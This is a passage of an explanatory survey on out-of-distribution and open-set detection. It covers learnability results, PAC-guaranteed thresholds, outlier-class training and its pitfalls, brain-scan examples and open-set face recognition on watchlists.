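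Open-space risk depends on the volume of a region, regardless of how often real inputs fall in it. A huge region that no patient's scan ever enters adds a lot to the risk, whereas an abscess with a value of 8, in the middle of the gliomas, is not in open space. Reducing the risk to zero would protect the hospital from mislabelled knee X-rays, but the classifier would still label that abscess a glioma.

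### Can any method learn to detect every unknown?

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies what a method can achieve when it trains only on known classes. The paper treats each problem as a pair of distributions, one of known inputs and one of unknown inputs. Detection is "learnable" for a family of problems if, as the number of known examples grows, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error its type of model can achieve. The same rate of convergence must hold for every problem in the family.

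If the family contains every possible problem, detection is not learnable for any type of model that can divide inputs into known and unknown in more than one way, because known and unknown classes can overlap. Suppose 10% of tumour scans and 30% of abscess scans look exactly alike. A detector must either reject these scans and lose 10% of the tumours, or accept them and miss 30% of the abscesses. Rejecting them causes fewer errors only if abscesses make up more than a quarter of all cases. Neither the 30% nor the share of abscesses can be estimated from tumour scans, so collecting more of them does not help determine which option is better.

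Ruling out overlap does not solve the problem. Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable over the family of all problems without overlap if the type of model meets three conditions:

- It has a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that it can divide into known and unknown in every possible way.
- For every input, it includes at least one rule that rejects that input.
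- There is no upper limit on the number of inputs that its rules can accept.

Neural networks generally have a finite VC dimension. For fully connected networks, and for softmax or energy thresholds built on them, a large enough network makes detection learnable when known and unlisted classes don't overlap if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. This result also assumes that mistaking one known class for another is penalized no more than rejecting it. Digital images technically meet the finiteness requirement, but the number of possible 64-by-64-pixel greyscale images with 256 brightness levels has nearly 10,000 digits. Because the result concerns unlimited training data, it offers little assurance to a hospital with a few thousand scans.

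Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the negative result and disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. They show that the absence of overlap is not enough to make OOD detection learnable, even when any type of model is allowed and the number of examples needed can vary from problem to problem.

Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection is learnable if every unknown input lies more than a fixed distance τ from every known one and the designers know τ. A detector can then accept only inputs within τ of a training example. It never accepts an unknown input, and it rejects fewer known ones as the training set grows. The number of examples needed may depend on the problem, but the same number is enough for every such problem if the known inputs of each also fit within a fixed diameter. Garov and Chaudhuri prove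 similar results without a gap if known and unknown inputs do not overlap and either all the known distributions or all the unknown ones have densities that change smoothly, within a fixed limit.

A gap between brain scans and holiday photographs is plausible, but a gap between scans of gliomas and scans of abscesses is much less so. Fang and colleagues say that unknown inputs close to the known ones may overlap with them, in which case detection may not be learnable. They leave a theory of detecting these nearby unknowns as an open question.

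They also give an exact condition for a case closer to a single hospital's, in which the family contains only finitely many known distributions and the inputs are bounded. Detection is learnable if and only if, for each known distribution, a single rule can come arbitrarily close to the best possible result on both the known inputs and every unknown distribution that might accompany them. Whether the hospital can learn to detect unknown inputs therefore depends on which unknowns might appear, and its tumour scans contain no information about that. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend the theory to AUROC and conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm".

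These theorems do not formally cover models that train on outliers. An outlier class adds information about inputs that resemble its examples. For other unknowns, designers still have to assume something, such as a gap between them and the known classes or a limit on what can appear.

### A guarantee based on scans from the clinic

Unlabelled scans from the clinic contain some of the missing information. In the worked example with equal numbers of listed and unlisted cases, the density of all clinic scans at x is half of 0.02 plus half of 0.2, or 0.11. A hospital that knew half its cases were tumours could calculate that tumours contribute 0.01 of this, which gives the correct tumour probability of 9% without any labelled abscesses.

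Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, apply the same subtraction to the scores of an anomaly detector. The hospital needs a clean set of known scans and an unlabelled set in which a share α of the scans are unknowns. The detector gives each scan a score, with higher scores for stranger scans. Let F₀(t), Fₘ(t) and Fₐ(t) be the fractions of known, unlabelled and unknown scans that score at or below a threshold t. Since the unlabelled set is a mixture of known and unknown scans,

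Fₐ(t) = [Fₘ(t) − (1 − α)F₀(t)] / α

Suppose 100 of 1,000 unlabelled scans are unknowns, so α is 10%, and that 80% of the clean scans and 725 of the unlabelled scans score at or below a certain threshold. The 900 known scans in the unlabelled set should account for 720 of the 725, which leaves 5 unknowns. The threshold therefore misses 5% of the unknowns and falsely flags 20% of the known scans. The algorithm picks the highest threshold at which the estimated share of missed unknowns is no more than a chosen limit, q.

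With real samples, the estimates contain errors. Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the threshold catches at least 1 − q − ε of future unknowns, where ε is an allowance for those errors. The guarantee has these conditions:

- The clean scans are independent draws from the known distribution, and the unlabelled scans are independent draws from a mixture of that same distribution and the unknown one. A new scanner in the clinic could break this condition.
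- Future unknowns come from the same distribution as those in the unlabelled set, although their share of all scans may change.
- The hospital knows α or an upper bound on it. If it has only a bound, unlabelled scans must also tend to score higher than clean ones, in the sense that F₀(t) is at least as large as Fₘ(t) at every threshold.
- The scores of known and unknown scans follow continuous distributions.
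- Each of the two sets contains n scans, where

n > ½ ln[2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))] × (1/ε)² × [(2 − α)/α]²

If the hospital has only an upper bound, the bound replaces α in both formulas.

The last condition is hard to meet when unknowns are rare. To be 95% sure of catching at least 90% of unknowns (q, ε and δ all 5%), the hospital needs about 7,900 scans in each set if half the unlabelled scans are unknowns, about 315,000 if 10% are, and about 35 million if 1% are.

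The formula's requirement is stricter than necessary in practice. On simulated data with 1,000 examples in each set and a target of 98%, the method caught an average of 96% of the unknowns when α was 10%, and 88% when α was 1%. But a loose upper bound on α can cause many more false alarms. In tests on six standard datasets, overestimating α by at most one percentage point raised the detection rate by 1 to 5 points and the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 points.

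The guarantee limits missed unknowns but not false alarms. If the detector gives abscesses the same scores as tumours, it can catch 95% of abscesses only by rejecting 95% of tumours too. Liu and colleagues exclude adversaries from the guarantee because an attacker does not draw inputs from a fixed distribution. The need for a fixed distribution also excludes a disease that first reaches the hospital after the hospital has collected its unlabelled scans.

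## How much does an outlier class help in experiments?

Object detectors have long included an outlier class. In many detectors, one network proposes regions of a photograph that might contain an object, and another assigns each region to a class. Many proposed regions contain only sky, road or wall, so the second network has an extra "background" class for them. Dhamija and colleagues remark that detectors kept this class through every change in design. To their knowledge, nobody had formally tested it on unknown unknowns before they did so in 2018. A detector's test photographs usually come from the same collection as its training photographs, so the background in them is mostly of familiar kinds.

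### Digits, letters and Devanagari characters

Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, with handwritten letters as the outliers, then showed it 10,032 Devanagari characters. They measured the correct classification rate, the share of digits that the network both accepts and names correctly. Unlike AUROC, this rate falls when the network accepts a 7 but labels it a 1. The columns below differ in how many Devanagari characters the threshold lets through.

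| Training | 10% accepted | 1% accepted | 0.1% accepted | 0.01% accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits only | 90.1% | 7.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Outlier class | 93.1% | 75.3% | 44.0% | 0% |
| Entropic Open-Set loss | 97.9% | 95.8% | 87.5% | 71.4% |
| Objectosphere loss | 97.9% | 96.6% | 91.1% | 73.5% |

The outlier class makes little difference if one unknown in ten may be accepted as a known class, but it makes a very large difference if the limit is one in a hundred. The last column depends on very few images, since 0.01% of 10,032 characters is about one character. The outlier class scores zero there because a few Devanagari characters got known-class probabilities as high as those of any digit.

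The outlier class did better on printed letters in unusual fonts, as expected, since the network had trained on handwritten letters. With 1% of the printed letters accepted as digits, the network classified 90.7% of the actual digits correctly.

The two losses in the lower rows use the same training letters but no extra class. For a digit, the Entropic Open-Set loss is the usual cross-entropy penalty. For an outlier, it is the average of that penalty over all K known classes:

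loss = −(1/K) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ)

Suppose a training scan shows a stroke, and the tumour classifier gives the three tumour classes logits of 4, 1 and 0. The penalties for the three classes are 0.07, 3.07 and 4.07, and the loss is their average, 2.40. The loss would fall to its minimum of 1.10 if each tumour got a third of the probability. Outlier exposure also uses equal probabilities as its target, and the two methods differ only in how heavily they weight the outliers.

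The Objectosphere loss adds a penalty based on the length ‖f‖ of the feature list, which measures how strongly the network responds to an image:

for a known image: λ × [max(ξ − ‖f‖, 0)]²

for an outlier: λ × ‖f‖²

Here ξ is the minimum feature length the designers want for known images, and λ weights the penalty. If ξ is 10, a glioma with a feature length of 6 adds 16λ to the loss, a glioma with a length of 12 adds nothing, and a stroke with a length of 3 adds 9λ.

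An ordinary network trained only on digits responds less strongly to unknown images, with an average feature length of 32, compared with 95 for digits. With the Objectosphere loss, the averages were 2 for unknown images and 77 for digits, but the Entropic Open-Set loss alone had already brought them to 1.5 and 50. This helps to explain why the two losses did almost equally well in the table. With some random starting points, the simpler Entropic Open-Set loss matched or beat the Objectosphere loss.

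The gains were much smaller on photographs. Dhamija and colleagues trained a larger network on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, using half of the broad categories in CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) as outliers and the other half as unknowns. With 1% of the unknowns accepted, the correct classification rate was 23.4% without outliers, 34.3% with an outlier class, 35.0% with the Entropic Open-Set loss and 36.0% with the Objectosphere loss. Multiplying the Objectosphere network's softmax confidence by its feature length raised the rate to 43.3%, but more than half of the known photographs were still rejected or misclassified. When the unknowns were images of house numbers, the outlier class raised the rate only from 46.0% to 48.0%, and the Entropic Open-Set loss lowered it to 42.8%.

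### Which outliers should the designers collect?

Dhamija and colleagues found that training the digit network on letters made it better at rejecting photographs, but training it on photographs did not make it better at rejecting letters. A network can separate digits from photographs by detecting a busy background, but it has to learn the shapes of the pen strokes to separate digits from letters. Photographs don't have those digit shapes either, so what the network learns from letters also helps it reject photographs. For the tumour classifier, scans showing strokes or cysts should therefore be more useful outliers than knee X-rays.

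Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, showed that a large and varied set of outliers can help even when the designers have not matched it to the unknowns. They briefly trained existing networks further with outliers from large general collections. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web, for small pictures, from the part of ImageNet outside the usual 1,000 classes for larger pictures, and from Wikipedia for text.

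The average AUROC of softmax confidence rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100. For Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, it rose from 66.5% to 90.6%. A text classifier for 20 newsgroups went from 82.7% to 97.7%. The image averages include easy cases such as random noise, though, and the results for individual test sets are much less even:

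| Known images | Unknown images | AUROC before | AUROC after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places365 | House numbers | 96.6% | 100.0% |
| Places365 | Textures | 66.6% | 91.4% |
| Places365 | 69 other kinds of scene | 61.5% | 63.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 71.4% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9% | 93.3% |

The 69 extra scene categories are the closest match to the abscess, since they are new members of the same broad family as the known classes. Outlier exposure barely helped with them. It did help the CIFAR-10 network reject CIFAR-100 images, but that result may overstate the benefit. Both CIFAR collections come from 80 Million Tiny Images. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR pictures from the outliers, but other pictures of the same kinds of object may have remained, which would make some CIFAR-100 classes known unknowns. This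 overlap can't fully explain the result, because it would also have existed for the CIFAR-100 network, which barely improved at rejecting CIFAR-10 images.

The variety of outliers mattered more than their quantity. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 network to different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes and scored it by AUPR, a detection measure that accounts for how rare the unknowns are. It scored 78.5% with 10 outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. Using only 50,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images worked almost as well as using the whole collection. If medical images behave similarly, a hospital would do better to collect a few scans of each of 30 unlisted diseases than thousands of scans of strokes.

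Outliers must also be hard to recognise by irrelevant clues. The text classifiers improved significantly when the researchers edited the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the known text. Without these edits, a network may learn little more than an easy way to tell where a sentence came from. The skin cancer contest winners had this problem when their networks associated missing patient records with the outlier class. Giving difficult outliers extra weight, however, improved detection of the hardest unknowns but slightly worsened detection of noise.

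Adding outliers from the start of training usually works better than adding them at the end. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network falsely rejected 34.9% of known images when the threshold was set to catch 95% of unknowns. (Hendrycks and colleagues treat unknowns as the positives, so this is the reverse of the usual FPR at 95% TPR.) Brief extra training with outliers reduced false rejections to 9.5%, and training with outliers from the start reduced them to 6.2%. The network trained with outliers from the start also had a lower error rate on the known classes than the ordinary network, 4.3% compared with 5.2%.

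### Can designers make their own outliers?

A hospital without scans of unlisted diseases might try to produce artificial ones. Hendrycks and colleagues tried adding random noise to known images, but the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else.

Hendrycks and colleagues had slightly more success with the generative network of Lee and colleagues, which learns to produce images near the boundary of the known classes. On CIFAR-10 it raised the AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, and further training on real outliers raised it to 97.2%. On CIFAR-100 the AUROC rose from 67.2% to 69.3%, and then to 77.9%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Lee and colleagues' method, because they had tuned it separately for each kind of unknown, while Hendrycks and colleagues used one default setting throughout. The generator was also an early one that could not reliably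 produce larger pictures, so newer generators might do better.

Other researchers blend pairs of known images, or blend their features inside the network, and treat the results as outliers. A blend of a glioma and a meningioma fills some of the space between the two classes, but it lacks any sign of infection that is absent from both tumours.

### An outlier class can make near unknowns harder to detect

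Bitterwolf and colleagues compared an outlier class with outlier exposure under the same training conditions. The known images came from CIFAR-10, and the outliers came from OpenImages, a large and varied photo collection. The table gives the FPR at 95% TPR, the share of unknown images that pass as known. The two middle columns are for different scores from the same networks.

| Unknown images | Ordinary network | Outlier output | Largest known-class probability | Outlier exposure |
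| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Celebrity faces | 76.0% | 1.0% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| House numbers | 47.9% | 2.4% | 7.5% | 9.6% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 53.4% | 56.4% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 72.0% | 55.2% | 54.1% |

The network trained with OpenImages as outliers rejected every classroom image, but its outlier output accepted more of the CIFAR-100 images than an ordinary network did. The largest known-class probability worked better than the outlier output on CIFAR-100, as the theory predicts when the unknowns differ from the training outliers.

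One possible reason for the 72.0% is that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were both drawn from 80 Million Tiny Images, while OpenImages was not. A network could partly separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages by the way the pictures were made, and it would then tend to treat CIFAR-100 pictures as known. This is a guess, but the outlier output did worse than the ordinary network on only two collections, CIFAR-100 and 80 Million Tiny Images itself. A hospital could cause the same problem by taking its tumour scans from its own scanner and its outliers from a public collection. The network could then mistake an abscess scan from the hospital's scanner for a tumour.

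With the roles reversed, so that CIFAR-100 provided the known images and CIFAR-10 the unknowns, training on outliers raised the FPR from 80.6% for the ordinary network to 93.9% for the outlier output, 84.5% for the largest known-class probability and 84.6% for outlier exposure.

These failures don't show in the averages. Over five combinations of known images and training outliers, the mean FPR fell from 60.8% for ordinary networks to between 19.3% and 19.6% for all three methods. This near tie weakens an earlier remark by Hendrycks and colleagues that classifiers with a reject class were less competitive than those trained to spread their probability evenly. Which of these two methods is used seems to matter less than the choice of outliers, at least on small images.

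A hospital could leave its tumour classifier unchanged and train a separate network to tell listed from unlisted scans. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a separate network of this kind failed to reject 83.8% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 77.5% when one network learned both to classify known images and to reject unknown ones. Learning to name the known classes evidently gives a network features that also help it reject unknown ones. Accuracy on the known classes stayed at about 95% when the tasks were combined.

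### Larger tests with ImageNet

Small pictures and ten classes are a long way from a hospital's needs. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) points out that other ImageNet tests treat all 1,000 usual classes as known and supply no outliers for training, which rules out some methods. Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022), in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, divided those classes into known classes, training outliers and unknowns in three ways:

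| Test | Known classes | Training outliers | Unknown classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dogs | 116 kinds of dog | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 things that are not animals |
| Hunting dogs | 30 kinds of hunting dog | 31 other kinds of hunting dog | 55 other four-legged animals |
| Mixed | 151 animals, plants and objects | 97 from similar groups | 164 from similar groups |

An outlier class often has many more training images than any known class, which could lead the network to choose it too often. Palechor and colleagues therefore weight each class by N / (C × N_c), where N is the number of training images, C the number of classes including the outlier class, and N_c the number of images in class c. If a hospital has 100 scans of each of three tumour types and 700 outlier scans, each tumour scan gets a weight of 2.5 and each outlier scan a weight of about 0.36, so every class has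 a total weight of 250.

One study compared an ordinary network with two other methods: adding an outlier class and training with the Entropic Open-Set loss. Both methods worked well on new images from the outlier classes used in training, but their performance dropped on classes the networks had never seen.

Newer work on the same tests favours the outlier class. Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, trained networks from scratch in five ways and combined each with several scores. One of the best scores, GHOST, divides the largest logit by a measure of how far the image's features lie from those typical of the predicted class. The table shows the correct classification rates for four of the training methods when GHOST is used and 10% of unknowns are accepted. The fifth method, ARPL, also uses no outliers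 and came within about 1 point of the ordinary network in the first row.

| Training | Dogs | Hunting dogs | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No outliers | 77.0% | 61.3% | 65.9% |
| Outlier class | 78.1% | 64.4% | 68.8% |
| Outlier exposure | 77.8% | 57.9% | 67.3% |
| Objectosphere loss | 78.0% | 58.5% | 68.5% |

The outlier class did best in all three tests, but it beat the ordinary network by only 1 to 3 points. With plain softmax confidence as the score, it beat that network by 5 to 6 points on the two dog tests and by less than 1 point on the mixed test. Van den Bergh and colleagues don't report how much results varied between repeated runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

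The benefit was far larger in small tests. When the same researchers used four CIFAR-10 classes as known classes, 50 CIFAR-100 classes as training outliers and 50 others as unknowns, the outlier class raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 91.6% to 98.4%. Outlier exposure and the Objectosphere loss did almost equally well. The researchers conclude that small tests with training outliers do not predict performance on large ones.

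### Why outliers that look like known classes can do harm

Van den Bergh and colleagues trace the poor results of outlier exposure and the Objectosphere loss to what they call "magnitude collapse". Both methods teach the network to respond weakly to outliers. If an outlier class closely resembles a known class, the network also learns to respond weakly to the known class, whose features become hard to tell from those of other classes. In the mixed test, differences in average feature length accounted for up to 38% of the variation in how well these networks handled individual known classes.

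An outlier class avoids some of this because the network is also trained to be confident about outliers. Suppose the tumour classifier has four answers, and the top logit exceeds each of the others by half the feature length. The top answer then gets 87% at a length of 6 and 99.3% at a length of 12. Training rewards probabilities near 100%, so it pushes the network towards long feature vectors for both tumours and strokes.

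The researchers reproduced the problem with handwriting, using digits as the known classes and the letters a to m as outliers. These letters include "i" and "l", which are easily mistaken for a 1. At the chosen thresholds, an ordinary network correctly accepted 94–98% of the 1s, depending on the score. That range fell to 66–87% with outlier exposure, 58–89% with the Objectosphere loss, and 67–95% with an outlier class.

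This complicates the advice to collect outliers that resemble the known classes. The digit network learned more from letters than from photographs, but training on the letters that look most like a 1 made it reject many genuine 1s. Similarly, if a hospital trains a classifier on strokes that resemble gliomas, the classifier may reject some gliomas, and an average over all tumour types could hide this. These errors may be acceptable if a doctor reviews every rejected scan, but the hospital should check each tumour type separately before deciding.

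### Training outliers are a poor guide to the threshold

Van den Bergh and colleagues also measured the share of all test images that each system handled correctly, either by naming the class of a known image or by rejecting an unknown one. This required them to fix a threshold in advance, using separate validation images. With softmax confidence as the score, adding an outlier class lowered the share from 83.7% to 79.0% on the dog test, from 76.4% to 65.2% on hunting dogs and from 78.2% to 70.7% on the mixed test.

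The likely reason is that the validation set contains no unknown unknowns. Its outliers belong to the same classes as the training outliers, which the network has already learned to reject. A lenient threshold therefore appears good enough on the validation set but accepts too many images of new classes. For a network trained without outliers, the validation outliers all come from new classes, so they are a more realistic test.

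The GHOST score removed most of the loss but also most of the benefit. With it, the outlier class changed the share of correctly handled images from 87.5% to 89.0% on the dog test, from 80.0% to 79.0% on hunting dogs and from 78.7% to 78.5% on the mixed test. These results are less favourable to the outlier class than the correct classification rates above, which are achievable only if the engineers can find the threshold that lets through exactly 10% of the unknowns.

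A hospital can reduce the problem by leaving some diseases out of training entirely. Dhamija and colleagues suggest training with about half of the outlier classes and testing on the rest to choose the settings of the Objectosphere loss. The hospital could use the same procedure to set a threshold. If it has scans of strokes, cysts, haemorrhages and multiple sclerosis, it could train on the first two and set the threshold with the others. The network would not have trained on the held-out diseases, though they would still be ones that somebody thought to collect.

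### Many outlier classes instead of one

When the designers know which disease each outlier scan shows, a single outlier class discards that information. It also forces strokes, cysts and everything else into one region of feature space, an arrangement Dhamija and colleagues objected to. Researchers at Google tried an alternative for skin diseases. Many skin conditions are so rare that there are too few pictures to give each one a reliable class, but a large collection still contains labelled examples of them.

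Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, use these rare conditions as outliers and keep each condition's label. Their method, hierarchical outlier detection, gives the network several "abstention" classes instead of one. The network learns to make a coarse choice between listed and unlisted conditions together with a finer choice among individual classes.

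Suppose the tumour classifier has separate outlier classes for strokes, cysts and haemorrhages. It gives an abscess scan 35% for glioma, 5% for each of the other two tumours, 20% for a stroke, 20% for a cyst and 15% for a haemorrhage. The three outlier classes add up to 55%, so the coarse decision is to reject the scan. This doesn't require identifying which unlisted disease an abscess most resembles. A program that reported only the most probable class would still call the scan a glioma.

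Google's *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2022) describes the task as near-OOD detection and compares two skin conditions to a truck and a pickup truck. Training on the outliers' labels may help because the network has to learn what distinguishes one rare condition from another, and some of those features could also mark a condition that was not in the training set. The benefit still depends on which rare conditions the training set includes. Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments with 10, 30 and 50 outlier classes give some reason to expect that more kinds of outlier would help, although those networks did not learn the outliers' labels.

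### Sorting unlisted cases into new diseases

Rejecting scans leaves a doctor with many unrelated cases all marked "unknown". Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Biomedicine Discovery*, try to sort such cases into groups that might correspond to new diseases. Their programs receive labelled images of known classes and unlabelled images of both known and new classes, and must assign each unlabelled image to a known class or to one of several new groups.

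In a test meant to imitate rare diseases, only the more common classes had labels. The images came from endoscopies, tissue slides, blood samples and skin lesions. Tang and colleagues added a component called SCAN to existing sorting methods. SCAN estimates the dominant pattern in each image, such as normal anatomy, and removes the part of each patch's features that matches it. It then gives more weight to patches where a lot remains, so a small lesion should have more influence on the result.

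SCAN raised the average accuracy of SelEx, an existing method, from 61.7% to 77.1% on known classes and from 51.8% to 54.2% on new ones. Accuracy on new classes of skin lesions was much lower, rising from 27.9% to 35.6%. But SCAN reduced accuracy on new endoscopy classes from 53.8% to 46.3% when the new classes were subtypes within known families of findings.

These figures are probably higher than a hospital could expect, because the researchers gave the programs the number of new classes and matched each program's groups to the real classes in whichever way gave the highest overall accuracy. A hospital wouldn't know how many new diseases were in its archive or which group was which. Tang and colleagues intend the groups as a starting point for experts, who would check and name them, and merge or split them where necessary. If abscesses formed one of the groups, the hospital could label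 those scans and add abscess to the classifier's list.

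## Why is an outlier class not enough in face recognition?

Once a hospital has enough labelled abscess scans, it can retrain its classifier with one more class and keep the same list of classes for months. This is rarely possible in face recognition. Police may add and remove wanted people at any time, often with only a few photographs of each, and nearly everyone who walks past a camera is on no list.

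Face recognition systems therefore do without a fixed set of output classes. Engineers train a network to tell many people apart, then remove its last layer and use the features, perhaps 512 numbers per face, as a vector. Two photographs of the same person should give similar vectors. The people an operator has enrolled form the gallery, and a gallery of people being sought is a watchlist. The face to be checked is the probe. The system compares the probe with every vector in the gallery, usually by cosine similarity:

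cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a probe scores 0.62, 0.31 and 0.08 against three enrolled people. The system names the first person. If the highest score were 0.41, it would report no match. Unlike softmax probabilities, the similarities do not have to add up to 1, so a probe can score low against everyone.

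Enrolling someone adds a vector to the gallery and needs no retraining, so a person can go from unknown to known without any change to their face. A network might learn to notice the signs of infection in an abscess, but no facial feature shows that a person isn't enrolled. Unlisted people differ from enrolled people only as much as enrolled people differ from one another, so every stranger is a near unknown.

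### One class for a thousand different people

*Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (Günther, Cruz and colleagues, 2017) tested what happens when a system puts many unlisted people into a single class. Its example is an airport that compares passing faces with a watchlist of criminals. Airport staff walk past the cameras every day, so the system can train on their photographs as known unknowns. The passengers, who are not in the training data, are unknown unknowns.

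The researchers used Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public collection of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. They treated people with more than three photographs as known people, those with two or three as known unknowns, and those with only one as unknown unknowns. The paper lists 602, 1,070 and 4,096 people in these groups, but Günther and colleagues give 610, 1,070 and 4,069 in their slides. The paper's 4,096 is probably a slip, because the slides' numbers add up to 5,749 and the paper's discussion also mentions 4,069 strangers' photographs.

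The training set contained three photographs of each known person and one of each known unknown. The researchers used an existing face network to turn the photographs into vectors, then compared three ways of scoring them. The simplest was cosine similarity. The second, linear discriminant analysis (LDA), learns a projection that moves vectors of the same class closer together and vectors of different classes further apart. It was trained with 603 classes, one for each known person and a single class for all 1,070 known unknowns. The third, the extreme value machine, used the same photographs but didn't group the known unknowns into one class.

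When every probe showed an enrolled person, the methods performed about equally well, and the best named 96% of the faces correctly. The methods differed when the researchers added people outside the gallery and strictly limited the false alarm rate, the share of those people whom the system matches to somebody. Plain cosine similarity then identified far fewer of the enrolled people. LDA and the extreme value machine performed well on the known unknowns. With strangers, the extreme value machine kept most of its performance, but LDA's identification rate fell sharply.

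*Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* suggests that strangers did not cluster with the known unknowns after the projection and so ended up closer to people in the gallery. This makes sense because the 1,070 people in the outlier class had nothing in common except their absence from the gallery. LDA can find a projection that groups their faces together, but that projection need not place a new stranger near them. The earlier objection to forcing all outliers into one region of feature space applies here too.

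The contrast may be smaller than it looks. At looser limits, LDA did better than the extreme value machine, even with strangers. At the strictest limits, the results depend on very few faces, since 0.1% of 4,069 strangers is about four people. However, the test favoured LDA by using the same photographs for training and the gallery, so the researchers expect LDA to do worse in practice.

Even the extreme value machine identified only about 60% of the enrolled people at a false alarm rate of 1%. Günther and colleagues calculate that, at this level of performance, an airport camera that captures 100 people a minute would raise about one false alarm every minute and miss 40% of the enrolled criminals.

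### How the extreme value machine works

A single threshold treats all enrolled people alike, although some have many lookalikes and others have few. The extreme value machine adjusts for this. For each gallery photograph, it measures the distance to the training photographs of everybody else, where distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. In the LFW test it multiplied these distances by 0.7, kept the 500 smallest and fitted a Weibull curve to them, much as OpenMax does with its most distant training examples. The probability that a probe at distance d shows the person in the gallery photograph is then

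Ψ = exp[−(d/λ)^κ]

The scale λ is small if other people's faces lie close by, and the shape κ controls how steeply the probability falls with distance. Suppose κ is 4. An enrolled man with many lookalikes has a λ of 0.2, and a man with a more distinctive face has a λ of 0.4. A probe at a distance of 0.2 from the first man gets a probability of exp(−1), or 37%. At the same distance from the second man, it gets exp(−0.0625), or 94%. With a threshold of 50%, the system would accept only the second match.

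The known unknowns don't need to look alike to help here, because each one shows how closely a different person can resemble someone in the gallery. Nothing in the method prevents it from accepting a stranger who looks more like an enrolled person than any training face did.

### Do better losses and better face networks help?

Vareto, Linghu and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss*, tested an outlier class with newer face networks. They left each face network unchanged and trained a small adapter network to convert its vectors into ones better suited to a particular gallery. The table shows the share of known faces identified correctly at a false alarm rate of 1%, using vectors from ArcFace, generally the strongest of the three face networks they tested. UCCS contains photos of students on a campus, and IJB-C contains many blurred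 or low-resolution video frames.

| Adapter training | LFW | UCCS | IJB-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adapter | 99.5% | 70.1% | 77.2% |
| Known people only | 82.3% | 66.0% | 44.9% |
| Outlier class | 89.3% | 67.1% | 38.8% |
| Entropic Open-Set loss | 98.5% | 71.3% | 69.2% |
| Objectosphere loss | 98.9% | 72.4% | 54.0% |
| Maximal Entropy loss | 99.0% | 73.3% | 70.6% |

On all three collections, an adapter with an outlier class did worse than no adapter. The researchers introduced the Maximal Entropy loss, which modifies the Entropic Open-Set loss to require a wider margin between known people. It beat the original vectors only on the campus photographs, by 3 points.

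Adapters helped more when the face network was weaker. With vectors from an older network, VGGFace2, the adapter with an outlier class raised the rate on the campus photographs from 44.9% to 55.1%. But an adapter trained only on known people reached 54.7%, so nearly all the gain came from adapting to the campus cameras.

The poor results on IJB-C partly reflect the choice of outliers, which came from LFW's sharp and mostly front-facing photographs. When Vareto and colleagues took the outliers from IJB-C itself, the Maximal Entropy loss did better than the original vectors at false alarm rates below 10%. However, the same people then appeared in the test as the unknowns, which made it a test on known unknowns. The researchers present it as a guide to the best achievable result, since a real watchlist system would rarely have photographs of the strangers it must reject.

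With an adapter, people can also no longer be enrolled without retraining. Vareto and colleagues needed between 20 minutes and three hours to train theirs on a desktop computer, which is manageable if the watchlist changes once a week. If police add somebody whose photographs are among the training outliers, they have to remove those photographs from the outliers, or the adapter will learn to reject the person they are looking for.

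Training on outliers helps much more against non-faces than against strangers. Face detection software sometimes picks out a patch of background by mistake, and the recognition system may then match the patch to someone on the watchlist. *Watchlist Adaptation* (Günther, Dhamija and Boult, 2020) trained an adapter with the Objectosphere loss and beat the original face vectors by a large margin, mainly by rejecting such patches. Unlike strangers, these patches share a trait that a network can learn, which is that they lack the features of a face.

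### The Watchlist Challenge

The campus photographs come from a series of public contests. A camera 100 to 150 metres away photographed students walking along a path at the University of Colorado, Colorado Springs, usually without their noticing. Many faces are blurred, turned away, or partly hidden by hats and branches. *Unconstrained Face Detection and Open-Set Face Recognition Challenge* (Günther, Hu and colleagues, 2017) describes the first contest. The entry with the most correct identifications named almost 90% of the known faces correctly, but it also made more than 30,000 false identifications, nearly three for every correct one.

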